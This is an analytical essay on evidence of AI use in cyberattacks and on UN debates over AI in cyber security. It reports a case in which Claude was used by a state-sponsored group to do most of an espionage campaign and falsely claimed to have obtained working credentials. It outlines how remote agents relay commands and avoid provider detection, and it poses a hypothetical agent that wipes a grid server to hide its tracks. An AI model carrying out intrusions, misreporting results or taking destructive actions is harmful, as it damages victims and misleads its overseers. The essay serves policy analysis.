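Better evidence of how AI is used inside a network began to appear in November 2025, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including much of what happens after entry, such as collecting credentials and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Some of Claude's output was false, including reports that it had obtained credentials which turned out not to work.

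Anthropic could see what the attackers asked of its model, so its evidence is unusually direct. But it named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a few human decisions may matter more than thousands of routine commands.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are easier to interpret. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a model became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the network was weakly defended and nobody was responding to the attack.

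The simulated attack ran from start to finish, so it included the work inside the network, where UNIDIR had expected AI to be least useful. The network was weakly defended, so the result doesn't show that a model could take over a hardened one. But the models are improving quickly. The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings governments and companies together, cites national AI security institutes' estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete alone. At the start of 2026, the institutes estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. Three months earlier, their estimate had been closer to eight months. The models tested in the spring of 2026 did better still.

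Both of UNIDIR's reasons assumed that attackers would train a model for one target and pack it into malware. A general-purpose agent instead runs on a server outside the target. Once the attacker has a foothold, the agent sends a command over a connection and uses the result to choose the next one. It needs no data on the target in advance, because its general training covers common software and it gathers details of the particular network during the attack. The malware only has to relay commands and replies. Persi Paoli and Dominioni had described the same arrangement in their account of an attack without AI, but with a person giving the commands.

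So agents remove both obstacles as UNIDIR stated them, at least for networks that an attacker can reach over the internet. If a network has no outside connection, the malware must still carry its instructions with it, so its size still matters. On other networks, the attacker's main difficulty is now staying hidden. Defenders can spot the agent's outside connection and cut it. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network also makes mistakes, which stand out to anyone who knows what normal activity looks like. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the provider may notice and close the account, as Anthropic did. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines.

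The ranking has held up better than UNIDIR's reasons for it. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the best-documented misuse is still "assistive", meaning that a person directs every step and uses AI to help with research, phishing or code. Partially autonomous agents come next, and fully autonomous attacks remain uncommon outside the laboratory. Most of the assistive work takes place outside or on the perimeter, where UNIDIR expected AI to help attackers most.

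This could partly reflect what investigators can see. The Paris Peace Forum explains that AI developers see requests to their models but rarely learn whether an attack succeeded. Companies that protect networks and devices see the attack but usually can't tell whether a person or an AI gave the commands. There is also no agreed standard for recording an incident as AI-related. AI use inside networks may therefore be more common than records show, though no one can say by how much.

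Figures on the speed of attacks are not enough to show that AI has changed them. The Paris Peace Forum cites a security company's finding that the fastest intruders now take a median of 72 minutes from entry to the theft of data, about four times faster than a year earlier. *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber* (Saillofest, 2026) puts the time criminals need to spread inside a breached network at under 30 minutes. Both figures cover the time after a break-in, and AI is a plausible cause, but better conventional tools would have the same effect. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reports that the agency does blame AI for a shorter time to exploitation.

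The Paris Peace Forum's white paper also relies partly on company data. Six of its 13 references are to reports by security or technology companies, and Microsoft and Google contributed to it. It is more open than UNIDIR's survey about what such data can't show. The Forum planned to publish an AI-Cyber Threat Index in November 2026 that would combine the partial views of AI developers, security companies and others.

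Persi Paoli and Dominioni warned that parts of their brief were speculative, and called it a "living document" that should change with the technology. Less than a year before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, they named agents inside the perimeter as a possible development. That was a good forecast for a 2024 brief aimed at diplomats. The 2026 survey was the obvious place to follow it up, but UNIDIR did not do so.

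### Gains for defenders

The other half of UNIDIR's claim, that AI helps defenders most inside their own networks, is harder to test. The British institute's April test had no live defenders, so it can't show whether an AI watching the network would have caught the intruder. Mraz and colleagues offer an example from the war in Ukraine, where AI reportedly blocked previously unknown malicious code and helped prevent large disruptions. Their source is a press article from Microsoft, which supplied some of the protection.

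Broader surveys are also encouraging but vague. The World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations use AI in cyber operations and that it has clearly helped them detect threats and find vulnerabilities. This doesn't necessarily mean that they suffer fewer successful attacks.

Some of the most promising defensive work of 2026 is on software makers' code, which the Intrusion Path barely covers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give defenders access to strong models that can help them find flaws before attackers do. Once the maker repairs a flaw, it is gone for every customer who installs the update. But repairs take time, and researchers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year, so defenders have to choose which to fix first. Meanwhile, attackers use models to turn published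 updates into working exploits. The Paris Peace Forum reports that the time between disclosure and attack is shrinking from weeks to days or hours.

This work also weakens UNIDIR's explanation of the defenders' advantage. A general-purpose model can find a flaw in a program without training on any defender's records, and an attacker's agent can work without data on its target. Defenders still have other advantages. They can inspect the whole network openly, test it as often as they like and disconnect a suspicious machine, while an intruder has to stay hidden.

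Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall is unsettled, and the Paris Peace Forum treats it as a question to monitor. The answer will probably differ between organisations. Mraz and colleagues warn that AI defences need so much data, computing power and energy that only a few well-resourced organisations may be able to use them, leaving smaller ones and some developing states more exposed. They are probably right about the gap, but computing power may not be the main cause. A hospital doesn't have to train its own model, because a general-purpose agent that can take over a weakly defended network could also test the hospital's network and list its weaknesses. Access to the strongest models has been a barrier too, though CyberScoop reports that the two companies' programmes have opened them to a wider group of researchers and organisations. Fixing the weaknesses also requires staff,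 and a small hospital may have nobody to install the updates.

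## How did AI enter the UN cyber talks, and what do states disagree about?

The UN's cyber reports first mentioned AI as one of several new technologies that might help attackers. Hardly any state now disputes that AI helps attackers, but states disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate and how much of the subject the cyber talks should cover. UNIDIR has made suggestions on both points, though there is little evidence that it shaped the wording states have agreed on so far.

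### The wording on AI

In 2021 the sixth GGE warned about new and emerging technologies in general. By July 2024 states in the second OEWG were naming AI specifically. They noted in that month's progress report, in a passage quoted by Persi Paoli and Dominioni, that AI and other new technologies could affect international security "by creating new vectors and vulnerabilities in the ICT space" (a vector is an attacker's way in). States had also noticed that AI could make malicious activity faster and better targeted, according to the invitation to UNIDIR's briefing that December, *Unpacking the AI-cyber nexus in malicious ICT activities* (2024).

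A year later, states changed the sentence to include benefits to defenders as well as dangers. In the OEWG's last report, the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), they wrote that new technologies could create "both vulnerabilities as well as security solutions". In the same paragraph, they noted that large language models and other generative models have made it easier to start attacking, for example with AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure.

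None of this obliges states to do anything. The passage is in the report's section on threats, which recommends only further discussion of threats and possible joint measures against them. The paragraph opens by saying that technologies are neutral in themselves, which favours rules about what states do with AI over rules about AI itself. This was largely the question states argued about in 2026.

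### The Global Mechanism

The General Assembly endorsed the final report in resolution 80/16, including its plan for the Global Mechanism, the permanent successor to the OEWG. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, the new body reports to the First Committee, works in two-year cycles with one substantive plenary a year, and makes major decisions by consensus. A review conference meets every five years. South Africa counted only four substantive plenaries before the first review conference, so a proposal that stalls for a year loses a quarter of the available time.

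The plenary goes through the framework part by part, from threats to capacity-building. Two informal thematic groups are supposed to work across all the parts and produce practical recommendations. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on capacity-building, and Australia and Egypt lead the other. UNIDIR gives the second group's subject as emerging ICT threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure, which includes AI although the description does not name it.

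Neither group had met by early December 2026. UNODA scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December, and the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, sent guiding questions on 16 November.

States had already argued over what the Australian and Egyptian group should discuss. South Africa, Italy and Singapore wanted AI on its agenda. South Korea, Germany and Ireland put more weight on ransomware or the protection of hospitals and other critical infrastructure. China objected to letting the chair pick the topics with the most support, because that would amount to a vote. It wanted either consensus on the topics or a right for every country to raise its own. China also pointed out that the group's mandate is broad because the OEWG could not agree on a narrower one.

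States also disagree about who may explain AI to the delegates. Companies hold much of the evidence on how attackers use it, but any state can object to an outside organisation's accreditation. Russia objected to four organisations whose expertise Italy had drawn on. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations. Egypt called a discussion of threats without a relevant pool of experts "a waste of time". China wanted experts to be chosen to suit the topics and did not want them to set the topics.

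### What states said about AI in July 2026

Many delegations at the first substantive plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July, agreed about the danger of AI, describing it as making attacks faster, cheaper or easier for people with little skill. Two automatic transcripts cover most of the debate on threats: the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) for the afternoon of 20 July, and a United Nations transcript of the same title for the following morning. The EU added that attackers were using new models to exploit zero-day flaws almost as soon as they were discovered. The Netherlands and Greece raised the use of agents and autonomous tools.

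The more informative statements were about particular weaknesses. Switzerland said AI was overwhelming many software providers, especially open-source maintainers, who may be unable to fix flaws in time. Mexico and Colombia wanted attention paid to attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use them. Vanuatu, where two cyclones struck within 72 hours in 2023, worried that a fabricated evacuation notice could send people towards danger. Algeria feared that a few actors would keep the most advanced AI capabilities for themselves and that the digital divide would become "a security divide".

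Iran was more reluctant to move on to new subjects. It complained that the OEWG's agreed reports had left out threats it had raised for years, such as fabricated attribution and the "weaponization of the ICT environment", and wanted the Mechanism to deal with these before adding others. This doesn't mean Iran thinks AI is unimportant, but in a body that works by consensus, unresolved complaints can delay a new topic as effectively as an objection to it.

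### Are new rules needed?

Switzerland made the clearest case against new rules. It saw no need for new voluntary norms or special confidence-building measures for AI, because the existing ones were not written for any particular technology and were broad enough to cover it. A norm against damaging a power grid applies whether the attacker uses a person, a worm or an AI agent. A norm written for today's models might also become outdated quickly. The *Australian Statement on Existing and Potential Threats* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2026) similarly called the tools already available "well placed" to meet the threats it listed. Kiribati, with a small delegation and a first submarine cable to protect, wanted states to carry out what they had agreed before considering anything new.

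The United States went further and rejected any new binding agreement, on AI or anything else. Its delegate argued that one was impossible while some members were attacking others, and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". The first argument is weak because states have signed arms control treaties with opponents they distrusted, and if bad faith rules out a treaty, it should also cast doubt on the voluntary norms that the United States defends. The difficulty of verifying compliance, which Vignard raised in 2017, is a better objection.

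On the other side, Türkiye made the most detailed proposals about AI. It asked the Mechanism to consider voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying highly capable models, "responsible access" to their most sensitive capabilities, shared risk assessments, and a structured way to exchange information about incidents involving AI. The 11 existing norms cover matters such as critical infrastructure, the use of a state's territory and help for states under attack, but none deals specifically with how companies develop or release AI models, and the Swiss argument does not address this gap. Under the closest norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a general-purpose model is not a malicious tool, even though it can write an exploit.

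Restricting access could also deepen the divide that Algeria described. If only a few governments and companies are allowed to use the strongest models, other countries have to defend themselves with weaker ones. Türkiye asked for measures that preserve legitimate civilian uses, but did not explain who would decide which users are legitimate.

Russia and Cuba want a treaty. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, reports that Moscow's delegation particularly emphasised legally binding agreements. Cuba called for a binding instrument to close "significant legal loopholes" and for a commitment to use ICTs only for peaceful purposes. The argument for a treaty is that a state that breaks a voluntary norm has not broken the law unless some other rule applies. Cuba's statement covered cyber security as a whole, however, and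 did not mention AI. A treaty would help with AI only if states first settled the disputes over self-defence and countermeasures that caused the fifth GGE to fail.

China called for updated rules, but the summary of its position paper does not specify their legal form. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance in the Digital Intelligence Age* (2026), the paper urges an effective response to the risks that AI brings to cyber security. It also introduces "digital sovereignty", the principle that every country should be free to choose its own AI technologies and suppliers without being forced to take sides. That principle would be hard to reconcile with strict limits on access to advanced models, so although China and Türkiye both want new rules, they might want different ones.

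### Where should states discuss AI?

New Zealand asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN talks on AI and to focus on building a shared understanding of what AI means for cyber security. Estonia did not want the Mechanism to negotiate international rules on AI governance, which other bodies discuss, but wanted the thematic group to examine AI-enabled phishing, the discovery of flaws, and attacks that manipulate or poison AI systems. Switzerland named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one process the Mechanism should avoid duplicating, and pointed out that López was involved in both.

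There are good reasons for such a limit. Small delegations cannot follow the same argument in several forums, and diplomats who specialise in cyber security may know little about how companies train and test models. But an AI company's decision to release a model can change the threat to every network. If the cyber body may discuss the attacks but only another body may discuss the release, neither can address the whole problem.

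Brazil argued that talks outside the UN on ransomware, AI in cyber security and intrusion tools must become part of the Mechanism, since discussions among like-minded groups have less reach and legitimacy. Brazil and New Zealand could both get what they asked for, despite seeming to take opposite positions, because New Zealand was talking about other UN processes. Brazil disagrees more clearly with Greece, which welcomed the Pall Mall Process, a separate initiative on commercial intrusion tools.

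The General Assembly's debate on military AI also overlaps with the cyber talks. In Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, the Assembly asked for states' views on AI in the military domain, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which could include cyber operations. Resolution 80/58 continued the debate a year later. If an army used an AI agent to disable another country's air defence network, states could discuss it in the military debate as a use of AI in war, and in the Global Mechanism as a hostile use of ICTs. If a criminal gang used the same agent against a hospital, only the Mechanism would be an obvious place to discuss it.

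UNIDIR works on both debates. It published a road map for the military debate in 2025. Its *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines which lessons from the cyber talks about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building could apply to the military debate. This fits Vignard's earlier advice to keep related talks separate but informed about each other.

### UNIDIR's proposals

In December 2024 Persi Paoli and Dominioni ended their brief with four suggestions, one for each part of the framework apart from threats:

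- On international law, states should connect their discussions about AI with those about ICTs, to find out whether AI raises any legal problems of its own.
- On norms, they should examine how AI makes the existing ones harder to carry out, and how it might help.
- On confidence-building, they should consider combining the existing measures with others designed for AI.
- On capacity-building, they should help countries defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks, and use AI to make up for a shortage of specialists.

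The brief presents these as themes for discussion and leaves a full assessment to later research. The third drew on some earlier work, since Puscas had done preparatory research on confidence-building measures for AI in 2023. Switzerland, which helped pay for the brief, rejected new measures of this kind in July 2026, so the institute and one of its funders disagree on this point.

UNIDIR has moved from making suggestions about capacity-building to holding events. In late November 2026, it held a three-day workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Putrajaya with Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (UNIDIR, 2026). Malaysia co-leads the thematic group on capacity-building, which was due to meet less than two weeks later.

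By April 2026 UNIDIR was taking a bolder position. In its commentary on the road to the Global Mechanism, it argued that governance of the area where AI and ICT security meet "does not clearly fit" the framework, and called this a gap that the Mechanism and others should discuss. UNIDIR gave no example of a case that the framework fails to cover. Switzerland takes almost the opposite view, so an example would help test the two positions.

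Suppose an intelligence service sends an AI agent into a foreign electricity company's network to copy documents. Its officers tell the agent to avoid detection and let it choose the steps. The agent wipes a server that turns out to control part of the grid to hide its tracks, and a city loses power. Under norm (f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its operation.

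The state clearly conducted the activity, because it launched the agent and gave it a goal, and the norm applies whatever tool a state uses. Intention is harder to establish, because the officers wanted documents and nobody decided to cut the power. If "intentionally" applies only to damage, the loss of service may bring the case under the norm. If it also applies to loss of service, the state can answer that the agent did something unexpected. There would also be a dispute over whether the operation broke international law.

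These problems are older than AI agents. Stuxnet spread to computers far from the centrifuges it was built to destroy, and a careless human intruder can also crash a server. But agents make the harm easier to excuse, because the more choices a state leaves to its software, the more often it can truthfully deny having chosen the harm. States could address this by agreeing on how to interpret the existing norm. They could agree, for example, that whoever releases an agent into critical infrastructure is responsible for the damage they could have foreseen. That wouldn't require a new norm, so Switzerland is right on this part of the case.

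If the agent runs on a model that a company in a third country released without much testing, norm (f) doesn't cover whether that country should have required tests, limited access or warned anyone. Türkiye's proposals address this gap, and here UNIDIR's doubts about the framework seem justified. UNIDIR would have a stronger case if it claimed only that the framework covers what states do with AI agents, with some difficulty over intent, but barely covers how companies build and release the models.

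### Has UNIDIR influenced the talks?

States mentioned AI in a July 2024 report, five months before UNIDIR's brief, and Persi Paoli and Dominioni cite that report as part of their reason for writing. In the brief, UNIDIR was responding to a concern delegates already had, although its earlier work may have helped to create that concern.

The brief could still have affected the final report of July 2025, because UNIDIR presented it to OEWG delegates at UN headquarters on 5 December 2024. The programme included speakers from South Korea, Microsoft and El Salvador, which went on to chair the Global Mechanism. UN Web TV has a 72-minute recording of the event, titled *Unpacking the AI-cyber nexus in malicious ICT activities*.

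The two texts resemble each other. Persi Paoli and Dominioni wrote that AI lowers "entry barriers" for less skilled attackers, and the final report has "reduced barriers to entry". Both also mention benefits for defenders, which the sentence quoted from July 2024 did not. But companies, governments and security researchers were all making these observations by then, and two groups who read the same warnings will often write similar sentences.

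A more distinctive borrowing would be better evidence, but the United Nations report's paragraphs on AI don't use the brief's main idea, the ICT Intrusion Path, with its three layers around the network perimeter. The phrase "network perimeter" appears a few paragraphs earlier, in a list of vulnerable equipment such as firewalls and routers, but it is a standard technical term and that paragraph isn't about AI. The report's concern for training data is closer to Puscas's 2023 study than to the brief, and many others had also written about poisoned data.

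Comparing the wording can therefore show that UNIDIR's work was compatible with what states agreed, but not that states drew on it. Showing that would require successive drafts that record when a phrase was added and who proposed it, or delegates willing to name their source. Influence on diplomats' understanding would be even harder to trace, because a delegate who learned what a phishing filter does from the brief would have no reason to cite the brief.

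There is better evidence that delegations take UNIDIR seriously as an authority on the process itself. During the July 2026 argument over procedure, China's delegate mentioned an upcoming UNIDIR event on the history of the OEWG and hoped the institute would explain the established practice to newer colleagues. China, which is not on the published lists of funders for UNIDIR's cyber work, was using the institute to support its own side of the dispute and evidently expected other delegations to accept UNIDIR's account.
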